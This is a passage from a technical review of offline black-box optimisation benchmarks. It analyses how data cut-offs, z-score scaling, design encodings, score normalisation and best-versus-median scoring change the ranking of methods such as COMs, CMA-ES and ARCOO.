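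The ranking is more sensitive to the cut-off at the bottom of the data. The fourth leading method, Tri-mentoring, trains three surrogates and uses their majority vote to correct the one that disagrees. The next table compares it with ARCOO when the top 10% of records are hidden, first with all the other records visible and then with the worst 40% also hidden. The best visible score is the same in both cases.

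| Mission | Best visible score | ARCOO, worst records visible | Tri-mentoring, worst records visible | ARCOO, worst 40% hidden | Tri-mentoring, worst 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini 2 | −136.3 | −60.6 | −55.3 | −66.1 | −98.4 |
| Messenger, shorter | −102.7 | −47.5 | −39.8 | −49.0 | −88.9 |
| Messenger, full | −153.6 | −133.2 | −123.0 | −84.2 | −155.7 |
| Rosetta | −83.4 | −56.3 | −48.5 | −50.5 | −62.5 |

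Tri-mentoring leads on all four missions when the worst records are visible, and ARCOO leads on all four when they are hidden. Tri-mentoring's leads are small compared with the spread between runs, but ARCOO's are mostly large. On the full Messenger task, for example, ARCOO leads by 71.5, and the two methods' standard deviations are 19.0 and 14.5.

Tri-mentoring seems to fail completely in some runs rather than do slightly worse in all of them. On the shorter Messenger task, its standard deviation rises from 6.1 to 24.0 when the worst records are removed. If six of the eight runs had returned the best visible design unchanged and the other two had reached about −45, the mean would be −88 and the standard deviation 25, close to the paper's −88.9 and 24.0.

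This agrees with the worked example in the previous section, where bad records helped by showing which regions to avoid. ARCOO may depend on them less because it estimates risk separately. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why ARCOO improves so much on the full Messenger task. Hiding 40% of the records may also have left the methods with less data.

The reversal is also less consistent at other cut-offs. With the top 20% hidden, removing the worst 30% puts ARCOO ahead on Cassini 2 and on the full Messenger task. ARCOO was already ahead on Rosetta before the removal, and on the shorter Messenger task it loses its lead.

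When Qian and colleagues discuss how the ranking depends on the data, they always hide half of the records and shift the visible band, so both cut-offs move at once. On the full Messenger task, ARCOO ranks last of the four leading methods when the top 50% are hidden (−130) and first when the worst 40% and the top 10% are hidden (−84). Its 15-point lead over CMA-ES in the second case is smaller than either method's standard deviation. ARCOO's gain seems to come from removing the bad records, because in the five settings that kept all the worst records, it stayed last on this task however many good ones it was given.

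Some results do not depend on the cut-off. CMA-ES comes first on Rosetta under all ten settings, with scores between −39 and −47. CbAS with autofocusing only matches the score of the best visible design on all four missions under every setting.

### A stability score that depends on the cut-off

SOO-Bench also ranks methods by stability, because in a real project nobody knows at which step to stop the search. One indicator is the ratio from the previous section, between a method's average score over all steps and the best visible score. Another compares the same average with the best score the method reached at any step. The overall stability score is the harmonic mean of these two indicators.

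Simple ratios don't work when scores are negative, so Qian and colleagues measure the scores from a lower starting level. The printed values fit a level that lies as far below the best visible score as the method's own best score lies above it. Let v be the best visible score, b the method's best score and a its average over the steps. The second indicator is then

1 − (b − a) / (2(b − v)),

the first is exactly twice as large, and the overall score is 4/3 of the second. A method that returns the best visible design at every step gets 1 on all three.

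A looser cut-off lowers the score of an unchanged search. For example, a search that averages −105 and reaches −75 at its best has an overall score of 1.26 when the best visible score is −357, but 1.01 when the best visible score is −136. The score drops because the 30-point gap between the search's average and best results is now large compared with its improvement over the best visible score.

On Cassini 2, as the hidden part of the dataset shrinks from the top 50% to the top 10%, the stability score of Bayesian optimisation falls from 1.24 to 0.99, while the score of its final design goes from −96 to −91. CbAS, which did nothing, has a stability score of 1.00 at every cut-off. With only the top 10% hidden, Bayesian optimisation therefore ranks below CbAS on stability, although its final design is 45 points better.

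Qian and colleagues' tables do not support their conclusion that methods from online optimisation, such as Bayesian optimisation, are highly sensitive to missing data near the optimum. The stability score of Bayesian optimisation falls when more of the good designs are visible, and its actual results barely change. The paper's text appears to count percentages from opposite ends in different places, which may have reversed the conclusion.

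### Moving the data away from the best trade-offs

Many engineering problems involve improving several scores at once, such as the power of an electric motor and its cost. No single design is best, so the goal is to find the Pareto front, the set of designs that nobody can improve on one score without making another worse. *The Offline-Frontier Shift* (Holly, Silber and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens as the visible data lie further from this front.

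They measure the shift as the average squared distance between the scores of the visible designs and the nearest point on the front. Using only the triangle inequality, they prove that the average squared distance of a method's designs from the front is at least the shift minus a measure of how much the method's scores differ from those in the data. A method that imitates its data closely therefore cannot get much nearer to the front than the data.

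The experiment varies the quality of the training data while keeping its quantity fixed. Holly and colleagues sorted a pool of designs by how close they came to the best trade-offs (the Pareto front) and removed 10,000 at a time, starting with the best. After each removal, they drew a new training set of 10,000 at random from the rest. They compared generative methods with evolutionary ones, which train surrogate models and then search with a genetic algorithm. GD+ is the average amount by which the proposed designs fall short of the front, so lower is better.

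| Shift between data and front | 0.461 | 0.486 | 0.513 | 0.545 | 0.585 | 0.632 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD+, evolutionary | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| GD+, generative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The evolutionary methods are better at every step, so moving the cut-off does not change the order here. Which family looks more robust depends on whether the increase in error is measured in absolute or relative terms. Holly and colleagues stress the absolute increase, which is larger for the generative methods (0.13 against 0.06). The relative increase is larger for the evolutionary methods (about 55% against about 39%).

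How far each family of methods moves from the data is a better argument for their view. They measure this with maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two sets of points. As the data get worse, it rises from 0.67 to 0.94 for the evolutionary methods but falls from 0.67 to 0.59 for the generative methods.

In this paper, the choice of measure affects the ranking more than the cut-off does. The usual measure in this field is hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that the proposed designs dominate. By hypervolume, the generative and evolutionary methods are almost level on the eight standard test problems, with the generative method slightly ahead on one, ZDT2 (5.67 against 5.57). By GD+, the evolutionary method does better on all eight.

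### Protein tasks

Protein datasets can also be restricted by the distance between proteins, which is easy to count as the number of positions at which their amino acids differ.

Trabucco and colleagues first tried a percentile band on a task to design brighter versions of green fluorescent protein (GFP). The methods trained on 5,000 proteins between the 50th and the 60th percentile of brightness. Nearly all the methods scored 0.864 or 0.865, and Design-Bench does not include the task. Methods that work so differently are unlikely to find equally good proteins by chance, so the model that served as the oracle probably gives about the same prediction for every good candidate. If so, moving the cut-off could not have separated the methods, as long as they all reached that level.

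*Improving Protein Optimization with Smoothed Fitness Landscapes* (Kirjner, Yim and colleagues, 2024) defines harder versions of the GFP task and of a task on AAV, a virus used to deliver gene therapy. The AAV task is to design a stretch of 28 amino acids in the virus's shell. The harder versions restrict the training data by both score and distance from the best proteins. In the medium versions, the training proteins score between the 20th and 40th percentiles and differ by at least six mutations from every protein in the top 1%. In the hard versions, they score below the 30th percentile and differ by at least seven.

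With only a percentile cut-off, a protein at the 40th percentile might be one mutation away from an excellent one, so a search that takes a single small step could succeed by luck. The distance rule excludes such proteins. It also directly controls the distance D in the bound by Lyu and colleagues, which a percentile cut-off changes only indirectly.

The two levels are less useful for finding out why a method does better on one than on the other. From medium to hard, the required distance grows, the best visible score falls, and the poorest fifth of the proteins returns to the training set. The first two changes make the task harder, but the third may make it easier, given how much the worst records mattered to Tri-mentoring in SOO-Bench. A version of the hard task that kept the 20th percentile as its lower limit would separate the effect of the poorest proteins from the other two.

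### The same method in different papers

There are few controlled experiments. Comparing a method's score in an older paper with its score on a newer benchmark, and attributing the difference to the data, is risky. Two papers that used the same cut-off illustrate the risk.

In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on the poorest 1% of the data. They used Ant, D'Kitty and TF Bind 8, and added three RNA sequence design tasks. Their method, OptBias, fits a Gaussian process to the few real records and draws 128 artificial functions that resemble it. It runs gradient searches up and down each function, uses the paths to train a surrogate that can adapt quickly to the slopes of a new function, and then fine-tunes the surrogate on the real records. OptBias had the best average rank of ten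 methods, 1.33, followed by ExPT with 3.33 and batch Bayesian optimisation with 4.00.

These results do not include a run on the full visible set, so they do not show how the ranking changes with the cut-off. But five of the methods were also tested in the ExPT paper, on the same three Design-Bench tasks and with the same poorest 1% of records. The table gives the score of each method's best design in both papers, with the 2023 figure first.

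| Method | Ant | D'Kitty | TF Bind 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExPT | 0.965 / 0.928 | 0.946 / 0.955 | 0.873 / 0.879 |
| MINs | 0.721 / 0.767 | 0.841 / 0.895 | 0.962 / 0.762 |
| COMs | 0.843 / 0.908 | 0.931 / 0.705 | 0.124 / 0.438 |
| BDI | 0.693 / 0.298 | 0.939 / 0.728 | 0.913 / 0.447 |
| Bayesian optimisation (qEI) | 0.887 / 0.482 | 0.896 / 0.816 | 0.439 / 0.928 |

Only ExPT's scores agree reasonably well between 2023 and 2026. On TF Bind 8, Bayesian optimisation rises from fourth of the five methods to first, while MINs drop from first to third. The cut-off is the same in both years, so it cannot have caused these changes.

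One known difference is that Nguyen and colleagues took the best of 256 designs, while Fadhel and colleagues took the best of 128. This would lower the later scores a little, but it can't explain why some of them are much higher.

The searches also start from different designs. In the 2026 experiments, a surrogate scores all the visible designs, including those whose real scores are hidden, and the search starts from 128 designs chosen at random from the 256 with the highest predictions. COMs, as Trabucco and colleagues originally designed them, start from the best record in the training data. This difference probably explains the two COMs results on TF Bind 8. The score of 0.124 equals that of the best labelled record, and 0.438 is almost exactly that of the best design in the whole visible set, so in both cases COMs apparently did not improve on the best design they could have started from.

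In the 2026 paper, Match-Opt, which trains a surrogate to reproduce the slopes between data points, and a simplified version of OptBias match each other's scores on all four sequence tasks (0.438, 0.129, 0.119 and 0.166). The standard deviations are zero or close to it. It seems likely that both searches returned designs already in the data.

Plain gradient ascent scored 0.293 on Ant in Design-Bench, where it trained on the whole visible set, and 0.734 in the 2026 paper, where it trained on only the poorest 1% of the data. This gap is much more likely to come from differences between the two implementations than from any benefit of training on poor data.

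The same difficulty affects comparisons between Design-Bench and earlier papers. The reversed autofocusing results on superconductors are the clearest case, because the encoding and the models changed along with the data. Trabucco and colleagues themselves note that earlier studies used different tasks and field-specific evaluation rules. Summary figures are even harder to carry over. In the 2021 paper, COMs performed best on four of seven tasks, but those seven included a protein task that is not among the eight in Design-Bench.

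Nobody has reported a test that changes the code version and the training set one at a time, although it would not be difficult. For a single task, running the older and newer versions of the code with both the older and newer training sets would take four runs per method. If the ranking changed with the training set in both versions of the code, the cut-off would be responsible.

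## How scaling and encoding the designs changes the result

Two teams can train on the same records and still give their methods different inputs, because each team chooses how to scale the records and encode the designs. These choices probably explain some of the disagreements between implementations. They are easy to overlook because scaling removes no information from the data.

### The formula, and what it does to a search

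Suppose the visible training set holds designs with d variables each. Let μⱼ be the mean of variable j over those designs and σⱼ its standard deviation. z-score normalisation replaces each value xⱼ with

x̃ⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ,

so that every variable has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores get the same treatment, with ỹ = (y − μ_y) / σ_y. A surrogate f̃ learns to predict ỹ from x̃, and gradient ascent runs in the scaled space:

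x̃ₜ₊₁ = x̃ₜ + η∇f̃(x̃ₜ).

After the last step the method converts the design back with xⱼ = x̃ⱼσⱼ + μⱼ, and the oracle scores the result.

In the original units, each of these steps moves variable j by η · (σⱼ² / σ_y) · ∂f̂/∂xⱼ, where f̂ is the same surrogate in those units. Scaling therefore gives each variable a step size proportional to its variance.

A robot leg with two variables shows why scaling matters. Its length has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and its angle has a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Suppose the score falls with the square of the distance from the best value, measured in standard deviations, and the search starts one standard deviation away in both variables. The slope is then 20 per metre for length and 0.2 per degree for angle. With a step size of 0.005, the first unscaled step moves the length by 0.1 metres, which takes it to its best value. The same step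 moves the angle by 0.001 of the 10 degrees needed, and after 200 steps the angle has covered about 2% of the distance. A larger step size doesn't help much, because above 0.01 the length overshoots by more each time.

In the scaled space, both slopes are 2, and with a step size of 0.1 both variables come within about 1% of their best values after 20 steps. Measuring the length in millimetres would have reversed the unscaled result, and the optimiser would have barely changed the length, even though the robot is the same.

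### One measurement, on a faulty task

Trabucco and colleagues' evidence for scaling is that gradient ascent did 1.4 times worse without it on Hopper. They normalised the designs and the scores together, so the result does not separate the effect on training the surrogate from the effect on the search.

The factor of 1.4 is also uncertain. Gradient ascent with scaling scored 1.035 on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 0.482 across eight runs. If the factor applies to that score, the unscaled version scored about 0.74, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation. Later researchers dropped Hopper because of a bug, which *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* describes as a problem with normalising and de-normalising the data. The only direct measurement of scaling in Design-Bench therefore comes from a task whose own scaling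 is in doubt, so the argument from the robot leg is stronger evidence than the experiment.

### A weak baseline becomes a strong one

Earlier papers had reported poor results for plain gradient ascent on a surrogate. Trabucco and colleagues found that it did reasonably well on most tasks, without tuning for each one, once they z-scored the data and multiplied the step size by √d.

They do not derive the factor √d, but it has a natural explanation. Each scaled variable has variance 1, so the average squared distance of a training design from the mean is exactly d, and a typical distance is about √d. This distance is 7.7 for Ant, which has 60 variables, and 71.6 for Hopper. If gradients are about equally long on both tasks, a fixed step size would cover a much smaller share of the distance on Hopper, and the factor √d compensates for this difference.

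With these changes, plain gradient ascent scored highest of the ten methods on Superconductor. On TF Bind 8, it and its two ensemble variants took the top three places. But on Ant, the plain version still scored far below the best visible design.

Trabucco and colleagues did not rerun all the tasks without scaling, so their results can't show whether the earlier comparisons measured the method or its scaling. An ablation by Tan and colleagues gives a better idea of how much the setup matters. They trained an ordinary regression surrogate on z-scored data and searched it by gradient ascent with their own settings, which scored 0.928 on Ant. In the same paper, the Design-Bench version of gradient ascent, which also scales its data, scored 0.273. It ranked 21st of 22 methods on this task, and a score of 0.928 would have ranked sixth.

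The step length is the most likely cause of the poor results on Ant. For continuous tasks, the search takes 200 steps with η = 0.001, and at least one experiment uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each variable's gradient by a running average of its recent size. With Adam, every variable moves by about η per step regardless of gradient size, so 200 steps move each variable by at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and the search stays close to the best visible robots. Plain gradient ascent has no such limit. If this is right, the poor results reflect how far the search travelled and are not evidence against regression surrogates.

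Designs still need to be scaled when using Adam. Without scaling, the leg in the example would move by up to 0.2 metres, twice the distance needed, and up to 0.2 degrees, a fiftieth of the angle needed.

### Methods that depend on the scale of the scores

Raw scores in Design-Bench range from below 1 on TF Bind 8 to several hundred on Ant, and some methods are much more sensitive to this difference in scale than others.

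MINs take the requested score as an input to a neural network. Trabucco and colleagues found MINs particularly sensitive to the scale of this score, so they z-scored it, but they give no figures for how much this changed the results.

The COMs training loss adds a squared prediction error to α times a difference between predictions. Multiplying all scores by 100 multiplies the squared error by 10,000 but the difference by only 100. With the same α, the difference would then have 100 times less weight relative to the squared error, making the method less conservative. Using a single α for all tasks therefore makes sense only if their scores have a common scale.

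REINFORCE, a method that shifts a probability distribution over designs towards those with higher predicted scores, keeps only surrogates whose validation loss is below a threshold, which is 0.25 for Superconductor. If the loss is the mean squared error, this threshold allows a typical error of half a standard deviation on scaled scores but only half a kelvin on raw scores, and probably no surrogate could be that accurate.

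Unlike the other methods, CMA-ES is unaffected by multiplying every prediction by 100, because it keeps the candidates with the highest predictions and these stay the same. The scale of the designs still affects it, at least at the start, if it draws its first samples with the same spread in every direction.

### Ranking losses and output adaptation

A surrogate trained on rankings also has an arbitrary output scale. Dividing all its outputs by 100 leaves the order of the designs unchanged but makes the gradients 100 times smaller, so a plain gradient search with the same step size hardly moves. Tan and colleagues solve this with output adaptation. They compute the mean μ̃ and standard deviation σ̃ of the trained surrogate's predictions on all the training designs, and search on (f̂(x) − μ̃) / σ̃ instead of f̂(x). They can then reuse the step size and number of steps that suit regression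 surrogates.

Lyu and colleagues use the same procedure for DAR. They justify it by saying that ranking losses don't change when someone rescales or shifts the outputs. That holds for the share of pairs in the wrong order, but not for the losses that the two papers train with:

| Loss | Adding a constant to every prediction | Multiplying every prediction by a positive constant |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | changes it | changes it |
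| Share of pairs in the wrong order | no effect | no effect |
| RankCosine | changes it | no effect |
| ListNet | no effect | changes it |
| Margin loss (DAR) | no effect | changes it |

Adding a constant to the predictions doesn't change their gradients, so only the right-hand column matters for the search. ListNet exponentiates the scores in a list and converts them into shares of their total, does the same with the predictions, and penalises the mismatch between the two sets of shares. The loss is lowest when each prediction equals the score plus a constant, so a well-trained ListNet surrogate's predictions already have the spread of the z-scored data and should need little adaptation.

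RankCosine does need it. Its loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the list of scores y and the list of predictions f. For any f, the smallest squared error that a rescaled version c·f can reach is |y|²(1 − cos²). When the list is the whole training set and the surrogate can rescale its output freely, the best RankCosine surrogate is therefore the best regression surrogate times a positive constant. Despite its name, RankCosine resembles regression with a free scale, though the match is only approximate because Tan and colleagues train on random lists of 1,000 records.

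This casts doubt on one of their illustrations. They fit a straight line to four points from a rising curve, one of which has a badly wrong score. The least-squares line has a slope of about −2.1, while the RankCosine line slopes up. They take the upward slope as a sign that ranking resists such errors, but by the argument above, the best RankCosine line must slope down too. They trained it for 1,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001, which can change the slope by only about 1, so they probably stopped training too early.

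The ablation of output adaptation is also less clear than Tan and colleagues suggest. Averaged over five tasks, adaptation raised the best score by 0.013 for RankCosine, 0.009 for ListNet and 0.008 for squared error. Squared-error regression on z-scored data already produces outputs with roughly the right scale, so its gain should be close to zero. That it gained nearly as much as ListNet suggests that much of the effect is noise. The optimiser may explain this, because dividing the outputs by a constant would make almost no difference if they used Adam throughout.

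Lyu and colleagues did not test DAR without adaptation, but they varied the margin, the amount by which one prediction must exceed another before the loss falls to zero. With a margin of 0, a surrogate that gives every design the same prediction has zero loss, so the loss does not stop the outputs from shrinking. A margin of 0 still ranked second of the six tried, as one would expect if scaling the outputs afterwards, or Adam, removes the differences in scale.

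### Turning letters into numbers

Gradient ascent cannot take a small step from the DNA letter A to the letter C. Design-Bench therefore converts each letter into logits, one number per possible letter, that a formula turns into probabilities. The search adjusts the logits, and the final design uses the letter with the highest logit at each position.

Converting a letter to logits requires an arbitrary choice of how much probability to give the letters that were not observed. It can't be zero, because their logits would then be minus infinity. If the observed letter gets 0.7 and the other three get 0.1 each, the gap between logits is about 1.9. With 0.97 and 0.01, the gap is about 4.6, so the search has to move more than twice as far to change a letter.

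z-scoring the logits removes this choice from the result. If a letter appears at a position in a quarter of the sequences, the gap is 2.3 standard deviations whatever the probabilities. It is therefore unfortunate that the two descriptions by Trabucco and colleagues disagree. Their main text says that for discrete tasks they normalise only the scores, and their appendix says that they normalise the logits as well.

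The gap also explains why Tan and colleagues, who z-score the logits, use much larger steps on the DNA tasks (η = 0.1 for 100 steps) than on the continuous tasks. With these settings under Adam, two logits moving towards each other would close a gap of 2.3 in about 12 steps. With the settings for continuous tasks, they would narrow the gap by only 0.4 in the whole search, so no letter would change.

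The conversion from logits back to settings may also have gone wrong on the image-network task, NAS. All three versions of gradient ascent score 0.433 for both their best and median designs, with a standard deviation of 0.000. The median MINs design also scores 0.433. Methods that search so differently are unlikely to agree by chance, so the cause is probably a step they share, such as this conversion. NAS also treats the filter sizes 2 to 6 as five unrelated categories, so a surrogate has to learn from the data that 3 lies between 2 and 4.

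### Changing the search problem itself

Scaling can be undone exactly, but a change of encoding can alter which designs a method can propose. The clearest case is Superconductor, where Trabucco and colleagues replaced physical properties, such as mean atomic mass, with 86 atom counts, because a chemist cannot work out what to mix from a combination of properties, even one that a real material could have.

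Every material now has a formula that someone could try to make, but the surrogate has to learn the averages that the old encoding supplied. The search also treats atom counts as real numbers, so a step can produce a negative count unless the method prevents it.

z-scoring interacts with this encoding in a way that may matter more than on any other task. Take an element that appears, with one atom, in 1 of every 100 materials. Its standard deviation is about 0.1, so adding one atom is a move of 10 standard deviations, and a search limited to 0.2 can add only 0.02 of an atom. For a common element with a standard deviation of 2, the same search can add 0.4. Scaling therefore steers the search towards adjusting familiar ingredients and away from introducing rare ones. That may be sensible, since the surrogate knows little about rare elements, but it is a preference about chemistry that nobody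 chose deliberately.

### Designs written as text

Designs can also be encoded as text. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* turns a design such as (0, 1) into a short text that names each variable and gives its value, preceded by a description of the task. A language model processes the text, so one surrogate can learn from tasks with different numbers of variables. The method, UniSO, has two versions. UniSO-T predicts the score as a sequence of digits. UniSO-N converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and trains a small network to predict the score from the embedding.

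For the main comparison, the researchers applied batch normalisation to the numerical surrogates, which scales values using the mean and standard deviation of each small batch of training records instead of the whole dataset. They did this to be fair to UniSO-N, which cannot use global statistics for its embeddings. Across nine tasks, the improved UniSO-T had the best average rank of the six entries, at 2.2, while the numerical surrogates averaged 3.1 and 4.1.

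The weaker of these numerical entries used gradient ascent. On three of the four space missions, its score was within 0.01 of the best visible design's score and did not vary between runs. The surrogate was not the cause, because the same kind of surrogate gave the best result of all six entries on the shorter Messenger mission when searched by Bayesian optimisation. Gradient ascent may have made so little progress because batch normalisation scales the numbers inside the network while the search still moves the original variables. A launch date counted in days would then hardly change over many tiny steps.

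The researchers acknowledge that global z-scoring is more common and makes a stronger baseline. Against 21 existing methods, most of them using z-scores, UniSO-T had an average rank of 9.8 on five Design-Bench tasks, behind six of them. Batch-normalised gradient ascent had lost to UniSO-T on three tasks, but the plain regression surrogate that Tan and colleagues trained on z-scored data beats it on four of the five. The way the baseline scaled its inputs is a plausible cause of this reversal, but the search settings also differ and UniSO-T had trained on fewer tasks in the second comparison.

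Encoding designs as text also introduces biases. UniSO-N did better when its language model started from random weights than from weights pre-trained on ordinary text. The pre-trained model put most of its attention on punctuation and end markers and little on the digits, which contain all the information about the design.

### Who should choose

If the benchmark fixes one scaling for everyone, no team can gain an advantage by tuning its own. But the rule favours methods developed with that scaling. Most recent methods take their default step sizes from earlier work on z-scored data, while a method like UniSO-N has no natural way to apply a fixed scaling.

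If each method chooses its own scaling, every method can run as its inventors intended. But researchers may tune the scaling of their own method carefully and run the baselines with whatever settings come with the code. The two results for regression on Ant, 0.273 and 0.928, show how much a baseline can lose this way. The benchmark's ban on tuning with the oracle only partly limits the problem. A team can compare scalings by how well the surrogate predicts held-out visible records, but cannot tell from this how far the search should go. Trabucco and colleagues left the question of how to choose the number of steps from offline data to future work.

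It is probably better for the benchmark to fix the encoding and for each method to choose its scaling. The encoding determines which designs are possible, so methods with different encodings are solving different problems. Z-scoring is reversible and leaves the set of possible designs unchanged, so it is closer to a tuning setting such as step size. A fair comparison therefore gives the baselines the same tuning effort as the new method.

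The benchmark must still compute the means and standard deviations for scaling from the visible training set alone, because statistics from the hidden dataset would reveal something about the designs that the cut-off removed. The scaling then depends on the cut-off. If scores are spread evenly and the benchmark hides the top half, the standard deviation of the visible scores is half that of the full set. Dividing by this smaller number doubles the gradient of the scaled surrogate, so plain gradient ascent takes steps twice as long with the same η. A method whose step size suits one cut-off may therefore overshoot at a stricter one, even if its surrogate is equally accurate at both.

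## How scores are normalised and averaged, and which tasks are kept

After a method returns its designs, the benchmark also scales their scores. The oracle's outputs are in kelvin, per cent accuracy or simulated reward, so they cannot be averaged directly. Averaging them means choosing a common scale, one number to represent 128 designs, a set of tasks and a kind of average. The Design-Bench paper reports scores in enough detail to show how much each choice matters.

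### Min–max normalisation

Let y be a design's raw score, and let y_min and y_max be the lowest and highest scores in the hidden dataset. Trabucco and colleagues report

normalised score = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min).

Tan and colleagues print the denominator the wrong way round, which would make most scores negative, but their tables use the usual order.

The paper gives most results in both raw and normalised form, so two results on the same task are enough to recover the minimum and range used to normalise it. On Ant, Bayesian optimisation has a raw score of 413.1 and a normalised score of 0.819, and plain gradient ascent has −100.3 and 0.293. The range is therefore (413.1 + 100.3) / (0.819 − 0.293), or about 976, and the minimum is 413.1 − 0.819 × 976, or about −386. The same calculation works for three other tasks.

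| Task | Lowest hidden score | Highest hidden score | What a difference of 0.1 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | about 0 K | 185 K | 18.5 K |
| NAS | 59.3% accuracy | 69.6% accuracy | 1 percentage point |
| Ant | −386 | 590 | 98 units of reward |
| D'Kitty | −880 | 340 | 122 units of reward |

In an average over tasks, a gain of 18.5 kelvin counts the same as a gain of one percentage point of accuracy. This equivalence follows from the best and worst designs in each dataset, not from a deliberate choice.

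The worst design can strongly affect normalised scores. On D'Kitty, the minimum is so low that a robot with a reward of zero scores 0.72. COMs and Bayesian optimisation have raw scores of 278 and 214, and normalised scores of 0.949 and 0.896. If the builders had left out every robot with a negative reward, the range would run from 0 to 340 and the two methods would score about 0.82 and 0.63. The gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.19, even though the methods and the robots they proposed were the same.

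A score above 1 means the method found a design better than any in the hidden dataset. The best Ant robots from CMA-ES have an average reward of 799, above the dataset's maximum of 590. On NAS, Bayesian optimisation found networks with 70.4% accuracy, for a score of 1.079. A score below 0 means the design is worse than everything in the dataset. REINFORCE scores −1.895 on NAS because its networks reach only 39.7% accuracy, about 20 points below the worst network the builders had trained.

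*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines quality relative to the best possible design, which would keep every score between 0 and 1. Its table lists a score of 1.915 for CMA-ES on Ant, so in practice the paper must have used the dataset's range.

The alternative is to take the minimum and maximum from the visible training set. A cut-off that hides only the best records leaves the minimum unchanged, so each normalised score is divided by the best visible score. Plain gradient ascent's 0.977 on TF Bind 8 would become 0.977 / 0.439, or 2.23.

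This change can't affect the order of the methods on any single task, but it can affect their averages, because each task has its own divisor. Superconductor scores would be 2.5 times as large, D'Kitty scores 1.1 times as large, and Hopper scores unchanged. On the five tasks that later authors usually keep (TF Bind 8, TF Bind 10, Superconductor, Ant and D'Kitty), COMs average 0.807 and CMA-ES 0.805 with the hidden range, but CMA-ES leads by 1.547 to 1.524 with the visible range.

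The hidden range is the better choice for a benchmark, because scores on the visible range would depend on the cut-off, as the ratio in SOO-Bench does. But an engineer would want to know how much better the new design is than the best one already in hand, and the visible range shows that.

### The best design or the median one

The 128 Ant robots from CMA-ES have a median score of −0.045, so half of them are worse than all, or very nearly all, of the 25,009 in the hidden dataset. But the best CMA-ES robots score 1.214, and no other method's best robots come close.

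Taking the best of many candidates favours methods whose candidates vary widely. If a batch's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 128 lies on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. A method with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05 would reach about 0.73, while one with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20 would reach about 0.82, although its typical design scores half as high. Doubling the batch to 256, as some authors do, has a smaller effect, adding about 0.2 standard deviations to the expected best score. Tan and colleagues reduced the batches of two methods from 256 to 128 for this reason.

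Scoring by the median design changes the ranking of the ten Design-Bench methods a good deal. On the same five tasks, CMA-ES falls from second to ninth, with an average of 0.408. MINs rise from eighth to second with 0.546, just behind COMs with 0.550. Bayesian optimisation rises from fifth to third, mostly because its median design almost exactly matches the best visible one on four of the five tasks.

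The best visible designs average 0.551 on these tasks. A method that returned 128 copies of the best design it was given would therefore have beaten all ten methods on median score. The medians are a better measure of how much a search worsens designs than of how much it improves them.

Tan and colleagues also report both measures. Their ranking-based surrogate with the ListNet loss comes first of 22 methods on both, but its average rank is 2.2 by the best design and 7.4 by the median. The version with the RankCosine loss comes second by the best design and eleventh by the median.

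The best score is also much noisier than the median. Three papers each ran CMA-ES on Ant eight times, and the average scores for its best design are 1.214, 1.712 and 1.915, with standard deviations between 0.73 and 0.91. The median score is −0.045 in Design-Bench and −0.041 in the paper by Tan and colleagues.

The right measure depends on how many designs someone can build and test. A laboratory that can test all 128 DNA sequences needs only one of them to be good, but a team that can build only one robot needs to know how good a typical candidate is, because it has no scores to help it pick the best one.

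### How far to trust the oracle

All of these scores assume that the oracle is right, but the two random-forest oracles are only estimates, with rank correlations of about 0.92 on Superconductor and 0.71 on ChEMBL.

The ChEMBL figure is probably a little too high. Trabucco and colleagues chose this laboratory test from the database because the forest predicted it well, and for most other tests the correlation was below 0.5. The highest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate.

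A correlation over the whole dataset is also weak evidence of accuracy among the best designs, because it is much easier to tell a poor material from an excellent one than to rank several excellent ones. If measured and predicted scores followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.92 over all designs would fall to about 0.74 among the best fifth, and one of 0.71 would fall to about 0.43. The held-out designs are also real materials and molecules, whereas an optimiser can propose very different ones. Kim and colleagues list inaccurate oracles as a general weakness of scientific design tasks and say they make evaluations less convincing.

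Papers can also use different oracles, so two reported Superconductor scores may not come from the same one. In the documentation of the benchmark's code, Trabucco and colleagues list seven kinds of oracle, from exact ones to random forests and several neural networks, with a preferred oracle for each task.

### Which tasks authors drop

Oracle accuracy is only one of the reasons that authors have had for leaving tasks out.

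| Task | Left out by | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GFP and UTR | Trabucco and colleagues | scores too similar to tell methods apart |
| Hopper | Tan and colleagues | a bug in the task's code |
| ChEMBL | Tan and colleagues | almost all methods score the same |
| NAS | Tan and colleagues | too costly to evaluate over several runs |
| Superconductor | Nguyen and colleagues | not among their four tasks, which all have exact oracles |

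**GFP and UTR.** The UTR task is to design a 50-letter DNA sequence that makes a gene more active. Its oracle had a rank correlation of 0.64. GFP was dropped even though its oracle had a rank correlation of 0.85, higher than that of ChEMBL, which was kept, so oracle accuracy did not determine which tasks stayed in.

The stated criterion does not fit perfectly either. The ten UTR scores lie between 0.684 and 0.707, a spread of 2.3 times the typical standard deviation between runs. On TF Bind 10, which stayed in the benchmark, nine of the ten methods score between 0.616 and 0.670, a spread of only 1.4 times the typical standard deviation. The tenth, COMs, has a score of 0.730, which disagrees with the paper's own raw scores.

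Eight methods scored almost the same on GFP, but Bayesian optimisation scored only 0.254 and CMA-ES 0.054. Dropping a task does not affect the ranking if every method scores the same on it, but dropping GFP did affect the comparison because it removed the task on which CMA-ES did worst. With GFP added to the five usual tasks, CMA-ES would fall from second place to eighth.

Besides the bug, Hopper has the noisiest evaluation. The oracle scores each set of network weights on one simulated run, whereas it averages 16 runs for each Ant or D'Kitty robot, so the best of 128 Hopper scores is partly due to luck. Hopper's scores also range from −0.020 to 2.056, by far the widest range of any task if REINFORCE's failure on NAS is excluded, so Hopper has a large influence on any average.

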